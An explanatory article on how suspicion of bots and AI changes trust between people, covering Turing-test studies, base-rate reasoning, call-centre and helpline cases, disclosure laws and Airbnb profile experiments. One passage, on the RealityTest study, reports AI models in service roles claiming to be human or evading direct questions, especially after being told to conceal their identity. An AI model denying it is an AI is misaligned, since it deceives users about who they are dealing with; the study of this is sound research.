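# How suspicion of bots and AI changes trust between people

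## What it means for people to suspect each other of being machines

People who communicate only by text or phone sometimes mistake each other for machines. In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, volunteers held two text chats at once, one with another volunteer and one with a language model, and had to pick the human. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, they picked the model 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each time they did, they also mistook the real volunteer for software.

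Mistaking a person for a machine, or a person's own work for machine output, is a false positive. Researchers have studied this error less than the opposite one. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Researchers have mostly used it to assess how good the machines are, but the test also has consequences for the people in it, because once a bot (an account, caller or player run by software) can pass for a person, talking like a person no longer proves that someone is human.

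Trust here means that someone acts as if the other party is what they seem to be, when they would lose something by being wrong. A tenant who sends a deposit to a landlord they have never met is trusting the landlord in this sense.

### Label, suspicion and spillover

Researchers measure several kinds of lost trust that sound alike, so people can easily cite a finding about one as evidence for another. For example, a woman might sell a used bicycle through an online market and answer buyers' questions by message.

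Suppose a site labels a seller's messages as AI-written, and buyers trust her less than they would if the same messages carried a human's name. This difference in trust is the disclosed-AI penalty. Experimenters measure it by keeping the text constant and assigning the labels at random. The result shows how people treat messages they have good reason to believe came from a machine, but not how they treat each other when there is no label.

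When there is no notice, some buyers decide from the messages alone that the seller is a bot, or that a chatbot wrote her answers. They treat her worse than buyers who think they are dealing with a person, and this difference is the suspicion penalty. It is harder to measure well than the effect of a notice because the experimenter doesn't control which buyers become suspicious. A seller's stiff and evasive messages may cause both suspicion and distrust without the one causing the other. Comparing buyers who read identical messages removes that problem, but a wary buyer may still be quicker both to suspect and to refuse. To isolate the effect of suspicion, the experimenter has to make randomly chosen buyers suspicious.

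Spillover distrust is the trust a human seller loses because buyers know that some sellers on the site might be bots. It can occur even when no seller has been labeled a bot or singled out for suspicion. To measure it, an experimenter compares a market where buyers know every seller is human with one where they think machines may be present, using the same human sellers in both. If buyers would send a deposit to 70 of 100 human sellers in the first market and to 60 of the same 100 in the second, spillover distrust is ten percentage points. The experimenter must count only the human sellers, because real bots that behave badly would lower average trust for reasons unrelated to people.

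Only this last comparison can show that the mere possibility of bots harms trust between people. A large suspicion penalty cannot show this, because buyers may trust suspected bots less and everyone they have cleared slightly more than before, leaving average trust unchanged.

### How well people and AI systems can tell

In text, people now do little better than guess when the machine has good instructions, and sometimes worse. In the San Diego experiments, with nearly 500 participants, judges also chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human 56% of the time. When the models were not given a character to play, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Even in a repeat with fifteen-minute chats instead of five-minute ones, judges still took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Judges knew that exactly one partner was a machine, so anyone who mistook the machine for a human also mistook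 the person for a machine. Outside the laboratory, people may believe that everyone they meet is human, so these percentages do not carry over directly to ordinary life.

A Finnish team predicted in advance, and put on record, that the machine would struggle with their language and culture, but the prediction failed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 completed games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that a smaller language offers much protection.

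Tests with one partner at a time are more useful here, because they give a separate error rate for real people. In earlier two-party tests reviewed in *Who are you?* (2026), judges recognised human participants as human only 66% of the time. The 2023 online game *Human or Not* produced similar results on a far larger scale. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. The Jerusalem Post reported that, in the first two million conversations, they recognised people 73% of the time and bots 60%. Models also sometimes passed for people in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), where 17 people and 19 models talked in anonymous rooms of four for three minutes and everyone judged everyone else in the room.

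People seem to be better at telling humans from machines when they ask the questions themselves. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, had judges read finished conversations, and the judges recognised the human speakers 66% of the time and the AI speakers 47%. When judges could put their own questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and a person, they made no mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, covers the enlarged version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026, and adds that the perfect record came from only ten conversations and disappeared when the researchers used Llama 3 instead, with its safety restrictions switched off. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, likewise found that people who only read a transcript judged less accurately than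 those who had done the questioning. Asking the questions probably does help, but all these models are old by now, and the advantage may not be large against current systems.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the clues that distinguish AI writing from human writing are gone or people overlook them. More than 3,800 judges saw pairs of short written answers to questions about stories of deception, irony and misunderstanding, with one answer from a human and one from a GPT model. On a standard measure of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, people asked to pick out the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same measure when it acted as the judge. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition also told the human and GPT-5 answers apart 92.5% of the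 time. Much of the information is therefore still in the text, but people either miss it or rely on the wrong cues. The experiment used single written answers, and results may differ in live conversation.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify which of two conversation transcripts had a human on both sides, using 557 pairs from the San Diego style of test. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, against 55% for the human judges. When the AI in the transcript had been told to play a character, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's held steady. But the strong judges were released after the models they were judging, and may have learnt those models' habits in training.

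In a study that reached the press in October 2026, seven chatbots acting as judges identified just three AI participants across 98 tests (Agarwal, 2026, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*). The study, by researchers at Paris Cité University, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) describes its method. Each chatbot could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions before giving a verdict and a probability. The partners were twenty members of the research group and the same seven models, which were given either minimal or detailed instructions to seem human.

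Müller gives the total as three correct identifications in 238 tests, which appears to conflict with 98. The larger number probably includes 140 tests of people (seven judges questioning twenty people) as well as 98 tests of machines (seven judges questioning seven models under two sets of instructions). Müller's detection rates, 6.1% under minimal instructions and zero under detailed ones, also match three out of 49 and none out of 49. So the judges very likely caught machines in three of 98 tests.

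The AI judges seem to have failed mostly by rating everyone as probably human. On average they gave the machines an 88% chance of being human, higher than the 78% they gave the actual humans. The judges (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that generation) were all more than a year old by then, and they assessed one partner at a time, so they could answer "human" every time. Hager and colleagues used newer models and had them choose between two transcripts, one of which had to involve a machine. Either the age of the models or the format of the test could explain much of the gap between the two results. The Paris result therefore doesn't show that AI systems can't tell machines from humans, and the benchmark doesn't show that they can do so reliably when judging a single stranger.

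People have found it easier to recognise machines in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of short recorded dialogues with nine speech systems from 2025. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as humans, and it was mainly their rhythm, emotion and manner that gave them away. Listeners also mistook human dialogues for machine ones 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese. The researchers had removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because the machines could not yet produce them, and this may have made the human speakers harder to recognise.

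### Why most suspects can be human

Someone who can tell bots from people much better than chance can still be wrong about most of the accounts they suspect if the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots, is low. If 50 of 1,000 accounts (5%) are bots, someone who suspects 70% of the bots and 20% of the people will suspect 35 bots and 190 people. About 84% of those 225 suspects are human.

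In general, with bot share *p*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the human share of all suspects is

(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *ph*).

The formula divides the number of people under suspicion by the total number of people and bots under suspicion. The table below applies it to the error rates above. The bot shares are illustrative, and the hit rates for speech span the nine systems in both languages.

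| Judgement | False alarms | Hits | Human share of suspects if 5% are bots | If 20% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 70% | 84% | 53% |
| Text chat, *Human or Not* | 27% | 60% | 90% | 64% |
| Reading conversations, Zhang and colleagues | 34% | 47% | 93% | 74% |
| English speech, Li and colleagues | 13% | 69–93% | 73–78% | 36–43% |
| Chinese speech, Li and colleagues | 30% | 69–93% | 86–89% | 56–63% |

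Suspicion is still of some use. In the worked example, a suspect has a 16% chance of being a bot, about three times the chance of an account picked at random, though most suspects are still human. For half the suspects to be bots at a 5% base rate, the judge would have to cut the false alarm rate to 3.7% without losing any hits, and none of the human judges in the table comes near that. A more cautious judge accuses fewer people but also catches fewer bots. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes the same trade-off for software that checks texts, the best of which makes far fewer errors than these judges.

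### When a few bots are enough to end trust

Whether it makes sense to trust somebody who may be a machine depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose trusting a human gains *g*, trusting a machine loses *l*, and walking away gains and loses nothing. If the chance of a machine is *q*, the expected result of trusting is (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*, which is positive only when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*).

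If trusting a human gains 10 and trusting a bot loses 90, trusting strangers is worthwhile on average only while fewer than 10% of them are bots. The limit would be 50% if the gain and loss were equal, and 1% if the loss were 990. People can therefore tolerate many bots in casual chat, where a wrong guess does little harm. When a wrong guess could lose someone their savings, even a few bots may make it sensible to refuse everyone, though nearly everyone is honest and human. Spillover distrust of this kind would not require any error of reasoning.

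Acting on suspicion can benefit the judge while harming people who are wrongly suspected. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, 50 of which are bots, the judge gains 10 by trusting a person and loses 90 by trusting a bot. Trusting every account gains 9,500 from the people and loses 4,500 to the bots, for a net 5,000. Trusting only the accounts that the judge clears gains 7,600 and loses 1,350, for a net 6,250. But the 190 people whom the judge turns away lose whatever they would have gained from the dealing. A false positive may therefore be rational for the judge and still be a loss for the two parties together.

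This depends on the judge being reasonably good at spotting bots. A judge who correctly flags 70% of bots and wrongly flags 20% of people can profitably trust the accounts that pass inspection until bots make up about 23% of the total. With the weaker rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, the limit is about 12%, barely above the 10% for someone who cannot tell bots from people at all. At those weaker rates, if 5% of accounts are bots, an account the judge suspects has only a 7% chance of being one. The judge should trust it anyway, because refusing would lose money and usually insult a person.

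People's behaviour depends on how likely they think it is that a stranger is a bot, whatever the actual likelihood. Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego experiments, told UC San Diego that people "should be much less confident" that the strangers they meet online are human. The evidence supports this as a claim about what machines can do, but the experiments tested how often a bot would pass as human and didn't measure how many bots there are. A reader who concludes from his advice that bots are common may become suspicious enough to treat strangers differently, even in a place that has almost no bots.

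The model assumes that all humans are trustworthy and all machines do harm, but in life some people cheat and many bots are harmless. It also assumes a single encounter with fixed stakes, in which the truster cares only about the average result. Someone who fears a large loss would stop trusting sooner, while someone who can start with a small deposit or easily check the other party could keep trusting longer. The model gives every person the same risk of being mistaken for a machine, although people who write or speak in an unusual way may face a much higher one. Finally, it keeps the false-alarm rate the same whatever people believe about the number of bots. If a warning about bots makes people readier to see one, false alarms will rise, and the human share of suspects will be higher than the table shows.

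## Human callers and service staff taken for machines

### The Café Prague call

People sometimes mistake an ordinary human voice for a bot because they expect one. In 2018 Google introduced Duplex, a telephone assistant that makes bookings for its users, by playing developers a call it had made to a hair salon. The woman at the salon booked the appointment and gave no sign of noticing that the caller was software. The developers knew it was, and laughed loudly when Duplex answered a request to wait with a casual "mhm".

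Later that year the technology site VentureBeat tried the new service by recording a dinner reservation at a restaurant called Café Prague. The employee who answered evidently knew about the recording, and she took the booking without difficulty. The caller was human, but when the video went online, viewers searched it for signs of a machine. One pointed to a pause of 1.5 seconds at the beginning. Another said the caller was obviously a bot because it gave its reason for calling so soon after the greeting. Another wrote sarcastically that this was just a human speaking to a human, and someone replied that the voice had fooled them. Journalists later learned that Google also used human callers, to give its system a baseline to learn from.

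Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall, two professors at the University of Gothenburg, analysed this call in 2023. In their account, listeners make two judgements at once. They judge whether each remark fits the last one and comes at the right moment, and they decide what kind of speaker they are hearing, such as a customer, a salesman or a machine. Each judgement affects the other, so when listeners change their minds about the speaker, the same words take on a new meaning. Ivarsson and Lindwall compare this to the drawing whose lines can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

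When the restaurant employee asked for a name, the caller began with "it's", stopped, and said "Her first name is Anna". People often correct themselves like this, but a suspicious listener could take it for a software fault or an imitation of human hesitation. Speaking more smoothly would probably not have helped the caller, because smooth speech can sound mechanical too.

People can also find meaning in meaningless answers if they trust the speaker. In an experiment published in 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had ten students ask a supposed trainee counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers. The students mostly took them as advice, but some became suspicious and were unwilling to continue for a while.

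### Lenny, the recorded old man

Lenny is a much cruder program than Duplex, but callers rarely identify it as a machine. It answers unwanted sales calls with sixteen recordings of a rambling old man who has trouble hearing. It can't recognise speech. It waits for about a second and a half of silence, then plays the next recording. After the last one, it returns to the fifth.

In *Using chatbots against voice spam*, Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) analysed 200 calls that telemarketers and scammers had with Lenny, a chatbot that plays recordings of an old man. The callers stayed on the line for an average of 10 minutes and 13 seconds, usually long enough to hear recordings repeat. Eleven of them, about 5%, said they were talking to a recording or an automated system. Seven others noticed that something was wrong but took Lenny for a confused old man. They thought he had dementia or tried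 to reach his nurse, and they still hoped to sell him something.

The sample probably makes Lenny look more convincing than it is. The server's owner chose which recordings to publish, and some callers may have realised Lenny was not a person and hung up without saying so. In a log of 19,402 calls to the same server, 78% lasted less than two minutes, although many of these were forwarding failures or calls that no salesperson joined. The longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes.

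The salon call, the Café Prague call and Lenny show that people don't sort humans from machines by performance alone, since a competent human was taken for a machine and a loop of recordings was taken for a person. But these cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. Viewers of the Café Prague video who heard nothing odd had little reason to comment. The video's title also told viewers that an AI assistant was calling, so the commenters' mistake was closer to believing a false label than to suspecting a stranger unprompted. The mistake didn't harm the caller either, because the restaurant had already taken the booking.

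Ivarsson and Lindwall warn that human-sounding machines may make people too suspicious of each other and damage their relationships, though their material doesn't test this prediction. To prevent this, they propose giving machines fluent but clearly synthetic voices, according to the University of Gothenburg's *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction*.

### Staff who have to prove they are human

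Many people have wondered whether a customer-service agent was human. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute, asked 503 UK adults whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 63% said they had, and around 90% of the experiences they described came from customer service. Their answers don't show how many of those agents were human, but many humans still do this work. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that employment in overseas call centres was still growing. People also mistake machines for humans. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung her about property, was software.

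Some call-centre workers say callers regularly accuse them of being AI. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* summarizes Bloomberg interviews with staff at the outsourcing company Concentrix. Jessica Lindsey, who takes calls for American Express, said customers shout at her to put them through to a representative. She coughs or giggles to show that she is human, or offers to say whatever the caller likes. Callers often yell and hang up anyway, and she sometimes ends up in tears. A colleague, Seth, estimated that callers ask him about once a week whether he is an AI. One woman questioned him for 20 minutes, including about his hobbies.

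Call centres make this worse in two ways. Callers often have to get past a recording or a bot before they reach a person, so they are already annoyed and thinking about machines. Employers also make staff follow a script, and Seth said workers could lose their jobs for departing from it. According to a researcher at the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, monitoring software can flag an agent for using the wrong words or tone. This leaves agents little room for the spontaneous talk that might convince a caller they are human. These are a few workers' recollections, though, and they do not show how common the problem is across the industry. Customers also shouted at call-centre staff long before AI, and some may call an agent a robot as an insult without believing it.

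Much better evidence comes from a mental-health helpline in India, where people in crisis exchange WhatsApp messages with trained counsellors. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 conversations from May 2024 to March 2025 for clients who suspected they were talking to AI. They found 1,157, or 1.5%. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

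All the counsellors were human and worked without AI assistance, so with few exceptions these suspicions were mistaken. Shah and colleagues allow that a counsellor may occasionally have used AI in secret. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many conversations, and so been right that those messages came from a machine. None of the counsellors were bots at any point, so an increase in bots on the helpline can't explain why suspicion tripled. Experience elsewhere may have led clients to expect AI, though changes in who contacted the helpline or in how counsellors wrote could also have contributed. The study counts only suspicions that clients expressed, and it doesn't measure whether the other 98.5% trusted their counsellors any less.

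The clients who voiced suspicion were somewhat younger and more often male than clients overall. In 250 of the 1,157 conversations, they said outright that they wanted a human, though they were already talking to one. Two said they would prefer an AI. Suspicion tended to arise when counsellors left questions unanswered or gave repetitive or impersonal replies, and sometimes when they took a long time to respond. A counsellor who is handling several chats at once and working from a standard safety script will easily do all of these things.

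In 84% of the suspicious conversations, the counsellor offered reassurance, for example by saying directly that they were not an AI. After that, 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, 48% moved on, and the rest kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Reassurance looks much more effective, but counsellors were not randomly assigned to an approach, and they may have avoided the question more often with clients who were already hostile.

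The helpline later gave its counsellors an AI tool that drafts replies for them to edit, send or discard. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 counsellors who used it, 16% of whom mentioned clients asking whether they were AI. In interviews, counsellors described using the tool less after this happened. The client's question no longer has a simple answer, because the counsellor has approved the message but may not have written it. Nearly all the counsellors found the tool helpful and most said it reduced their stress, so a counsellor who gives it up to seem more human loses those benefits.

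Some counsellors in this second study thought that instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing made clients suspicious. In Shah and colleagues' data, slow replies were one of the triggers. Both may be right, since a delay can suggest a system that has stalled and an instant answer can suggest one that doesn't need to type. A client who already wonders whether the counsellor is a machine may therefore find any reply speed suspicious.

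### Proof from someone else

 

In *A Source Thought I Was a Bot*, the journalist Gabe Bullard (2026) describes spending a few weeks early in 2026 emailing a potential source to arrange an interview. She kept going silent, although the story was neither sensitive nor scandalous. When they finally spoke, she explained that she hadn't been sure whether his email was a scam. She had replied only after a mutual contact, who had met Bullard in person, confirmed that he was real.

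Despite the title, she described fearing a scam, which a human could also have been running. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to answer an email, but it matters when her silence is used as evidence. Her silence shows a general wariness of strangers online, and at most part of that comes from bots.

Bullard now writes from an address tied to his own website and, before asking for an interview, offers a conversation about the story in which the other person can question him. He says that far more people reply, but he gives no figures and changed several things at once. This approach takes time that many publishers don't allow. His mutual contact's word was also harder to fake than Lindsey's coughing, since software can produce a cough but can't easily get a trusted acquaintance to vouch for it.

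### What field experiments measure

No one in these accounts assigned suspicion at random, so they can't show how much business or goodwill is lost because of it. Field experiments have mostly tested what happens when a real bot identifies itself as a bot, which is easier to control.

The largest drop in sales comes from an experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*) were randomly assigned to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought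 it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, by Xu, Dai and Yan, reports a much smaller penalty in an experiment in which a voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers for a platform that matches them with loads. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two percentages measure different outcomes, purchases and responses, but the setting probably matters too, because a driver may want the work whoever is offering it, while few people welcome a sales call.

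Xu, Dai and Yan also gave the bot interjections and filler words. These raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and the length of conversations by almost 25%, and they helped even when the bot had disclosed what it was. The benefit to the platform gives companies a commercial reason to build in hesitations, which is bad for human callers because people might otherwise take hesitations as signs of a human.

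Both experiments measure the penalty when a caller is disclosed as an AI, so the 80% loss of sales can't be assumed to apply to a human salesperson whom customers suspect of being a bot. A customer who only suspects a bot is less certain than one whom the bot has told, and may change their mind during the call. Some loss is still plausible, because customers in the experiments reacted to what they believed about the caller even when the script stayed the same.

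There is less evidence about people doubting whether human agents are human. The Institute for Public Relations summarises two studies of live chat with organisations, with 172 and 375 participants. More than a third mistook a machine for a human or a human for a machine, and participants trusted an agent less when they perceived it as a machine. Suspicion may have lowered their trust, but an agent's unhelpful manner could also have made it seem both machine-like and less trustworthy.

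In a year-long experiment with 138 customer-service agents and more than 250,000 conversations, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied what happened when an AI suggested replies to human agents. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that the agents answered 22% faster and that their messages scored higher for empathy. But when a bot had failed to solve a problem and passed the customer to a human, a very quick reply made the customer suspect that they were still talking to the bot. In these cases, slower replies improved customers' sentiment. Estimates from the same experiment suggest that the AI would cut a new agent's response time by about 70%, so new agents may be especially likely to be taken for bots.

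Companies can also tell customers that people are involved. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied a chat service in which a bot answers routine requests and employees handle the rest in the same chat window. When customers learned that employees worked alongside the bot, they wrote more as they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. The bot could then handle fewer of their requests, so employees had more work. This suggests that when customers don't know a person may be reading, some human staff receive messages written for a machine.

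Showing customers who an employee is may build trust, but it can also expose the employee to prejudice. Temple University's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* describes two field experiments on platforms that handle complaints. Customers were more satisfied and trusting when they could see who was helping them, and staff responded faster when they knew customers could see their identity. But customers preferred staff from the ethnic majority. A name or photograph offered as proof of being human would therefore help some workers more than others.

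### Disclosure laws and the people without labels

California and the European Union both have laws about undisclosed bots. California's, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so sell them something or influence their vote. Operators are not liable if they clearly disclose the bot. Because the law requires an intent to deceive and defines a bot as an automated online account, it fits a chat window or a social media profile better than a phone call like Duplex's.

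Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty covers speech as well as text and doesn't depend on an intent to deceive. It doesn't apply where the AI's nature would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used in law enforcement. Under the Act's timetable, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Neither law requires a company to confirm that a human agent is human.

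If every bot were labelled, any unlabelled agent would be human. When only some bots are labelled, a missing label just makes it more likely that the agent is human. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 chat agents are bots. If the company labels 18 of them, 2 of the 82 unlabelled agents are bots, or about 2.4%. If it labels only 10, then 10 of the 90 unlabelled agents are bots, or about 11%. In the earlier example, trust was worthwhile only if the chance of dealing with a bot was below 10%, so at those stakes labelling half the bots would not quite be enough.

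This calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled bots are equally dangerous, which is unlikely. Fraudsters won't label their bots, so if honest companies label theirs, the unlabelled ones will tend to be the most dangerous. But honest companies also have a reason to hide their bots if disclosure reduces sales by anything close to what Luo and colleagues measured.

Customers can't rely on asking, either. In *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and only 31% of their questions were direct. The researchers then put the direct questions to AI models playing roles such as a bank's service agent. The models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of text replies and 10% to 57% of spoken ones, depending on the model. In the rest, they claimed to be human or evaded the question. After a single instruction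 to conceal their identity, even the best models disclosed it less than 30% of the time. A human agent who says "I'm a real person" is making a claim that a bot might also make, although the helpline clients often accepted it.

Experiments on bot disclosure compare labelled bots with unlabelled ones, so they don't show whether labels reassure people about unlabelled humans. Customers who see a company label its bots may be more willing to believe that unlabelled staff are human, or the labels may remind them how many bots there are and make them more suspicious. To find out, a company could introduce labels for some customers and not others, and compare how the two groups treat the same human staff. Laboratory games come closer to this design because experimenters control what players know about their partners. Certified human accounts would take the opposite approach and label the people.

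Labels are most likely to reassure customers who contact a company they already know, because those customers can learn whether it labels its bots consistently. Labels are much less help to someone like Bullard, who writes to strangers. His source had no reason to think a scammer would obey a disclosure law, so she could infer almost nothing from the lack of a label on his email.

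## Profiles and messages that might have been written by AI

Readers may know that a real person sent a message but doubt that the person wrote it. AI-mediated communication means messages between people that AI has written, edited or suggested, such as a landlord's profile drafted by a chatbot or a reply proposed by an email program. The sender can still be held to the message, so the doubt is about their effort, ability or sincerity. The idea that such doubts could damage trust between people comes largely from a set of experiments on Airbnb hosts.

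### The Airbnb experiments

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked American crowdworkers to imagine choosing a host on a lodging site. Each participant read ten short profiles and rated each host from 0 to 100 on three statements: that the host keeps a clean, safe and comfortable home, will care about the guest's needs, and will not intentionally harm, overcharge or scam the guest. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Real hosts had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about the authorship.

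The first experiment had 389 participants after exclusions. One group believed that the hosts had written their own profiles. The other group learned that the site had an AI system that wrote hosts' profiles, watched a ten-second video of it at work and saw a reminder on every profile. Both groups gave the profiles an average score of 66.64. The measure could detect differences, because profiles that had done well in earlier research scored 75.4 and those that had done badly scored 57.8.

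Just under 200 new participants then read the same ten profiles after hearing that AI had written some and hosts the others, but not which. They rated each profile from 1 (definitely human-written) to 6 (definitely AI-generated). Each step towards AI went with a trust score 2.5 points lower for hosts with good earlier ratings and about 0.8 points lower for the rest. A well-regarded host scored roughly 12.5 points lower with a reader who was sure AI wrote the profile than with one who was sure a human did. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. People show this effect when they believe that human and AI texts are mixed and place less trust in those they think AI wrote.

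This was a suspicion penalty, but its cause was unclear, since participants might have called a profile AI-written because they disliked it. For a third experiment, the researchers picked the suspicious profiles in advance. Eighty other people judged 100 profiles of real hosts, and the researchers kept the 15 that seemed most like AI and the 15 that seemed most human, all of average trustworthiness. Then 208 participants each rated five AI-like and five human-like profiles. A control group believed that hosts had written all the profiles, while three other groups were told that some were written by AI and some by hosts. One of these groups saw no labels. Another saw the AI-like profiles labeled as generated and the human-like ones as regular. The third had to guess whether AI or the host had written each profile before rating the host.

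### Who lost trust in the mixed groups

The table shows average trust scores, calculated from the regression that Jakesch and colleagues published.

| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | All profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote everything | 69.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| Mixed, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Mixed, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| Mixed, guessing the author first | 69.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

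Participants in the mixed groups trusted human-like profiles slightly more than the control group did, by 0.1 to 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Real hosts had written all the profiles, so the last column tests for spillover distrust. Compared with the control group, average trust was 0.7 points higher without labels, 0.2 points lower with labels, and 2.4 points lower when participants had to guess each profile's author. The 2.4-point drop is also within the range of chance. Knowing about the mixture mostly changed which hosts people trusted and had little effect on average trust.

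In the row without labels, the replicant effect also looks weaker than its reputation suggests. AI-like hosts scored less than a point below the control group. Most of the shift between the two kinds of profile came from higher scores for the human-like ones, and it was statistically significant only after the analysis accounted for differences in how trusting participants were. AI-like hosts lost 2.4 points when labels drew attention to the author and 4.9 points when the guessing task did.

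The experiment is good evidence against a large spillover but can't rule out a small one. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error means human-like hosts could have lost up to 2.5 points in the group without labels and nearly 5 in the guessing group. The researchers also removed participants whose average rating was far from everyone else's, which could have excluded someone who reacted to the mixture by distrusting every host. The imaginary AI only wrote descriptions of real people, and guests would have more reason to be wary of everyone on a site where some hosts might not exist.

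### Why AI help counts against a sender

Jakesch and colleagues think that a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles makes people notice authorship. If every host uses the same system, authorship doesn't help a guest choose between them, so guests go by the usual clues. Clear labels also lowered trust, so uncertainty about the author can't be the whole explanation. In their comments, participants rarely questioned the accuracy of AI profiles. They complained that the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and one called them "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

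In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI help makes people think badly of a sender or only makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. In the larger of two experiments, 280 participants imagined working on a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half of them also saw a note that AI had helped write parts of the message. The note lowered John's rating for warmth, which includes kindness and trustworthiness, from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked them. When he bragged or blamed them, the rating was slightly higher with the note, but not significantly.

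The results suggest that people gave less weight to both John's kind words and his unkind ones when he used AI. If they had simply taken AI use as a sign of bad character, he should have lost warmth whatever he wrote. Asked why John had used AI, participants mostly said that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 coded answers suggested that he didn't care about the recipient. He did seem less competent when he used AI. A 2026 review, *Human 2.0?*, likewise ties the bad reactions less to AI itself than to the sense that someone has outsourced personal effort. Clients who hire a freelance writer are paying partly for that effort, so suspicion may do more harm there.

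By this account, a friendly host profile should count for less if AI wrote it. Yet guests in the first Airbnb experiment trusted hosts just as much when they believed AI had written all the profiles. AI use can still count against a sender when people see only one message and have no human-written ones to compare it with. Khadpe and colleagues' participants rated John as less warm in that situation, and Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, also found a large penalty when people judged the sender of a single email.

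The difference may depend on whether the sender had a choice about using AI. On the imaginary lodging site, AI wrote everyone's profile, so readers could infer nothing about a particular host from its use, but John could have written his own apology. None of these experiments varied whether the sender had a choice, so this explanation is untested.

There is plenty of other evidence that people trust someone less after learning that person used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, that found this effect whether or not participants had already suspected AI use.

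Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, reports that labelling messages as AI-assisted had no significant effect on how readers judged them. Volunteers read 18 short messages on topics such as films, gossip and meeting up. A third of the messages had a label saying that AI had helped, a third had a label saying that it had not, and a third had no label. Ratings of tone, clarity and how well the writer conveyed their intent hardly differed. Diamond suggests that AI may have become so common that people now react as they did when all the Airbnb profiles were supposedly AI-written. But these volunteers saw messages with and without AI labels together, and the replicant effect should appear under those conditions.

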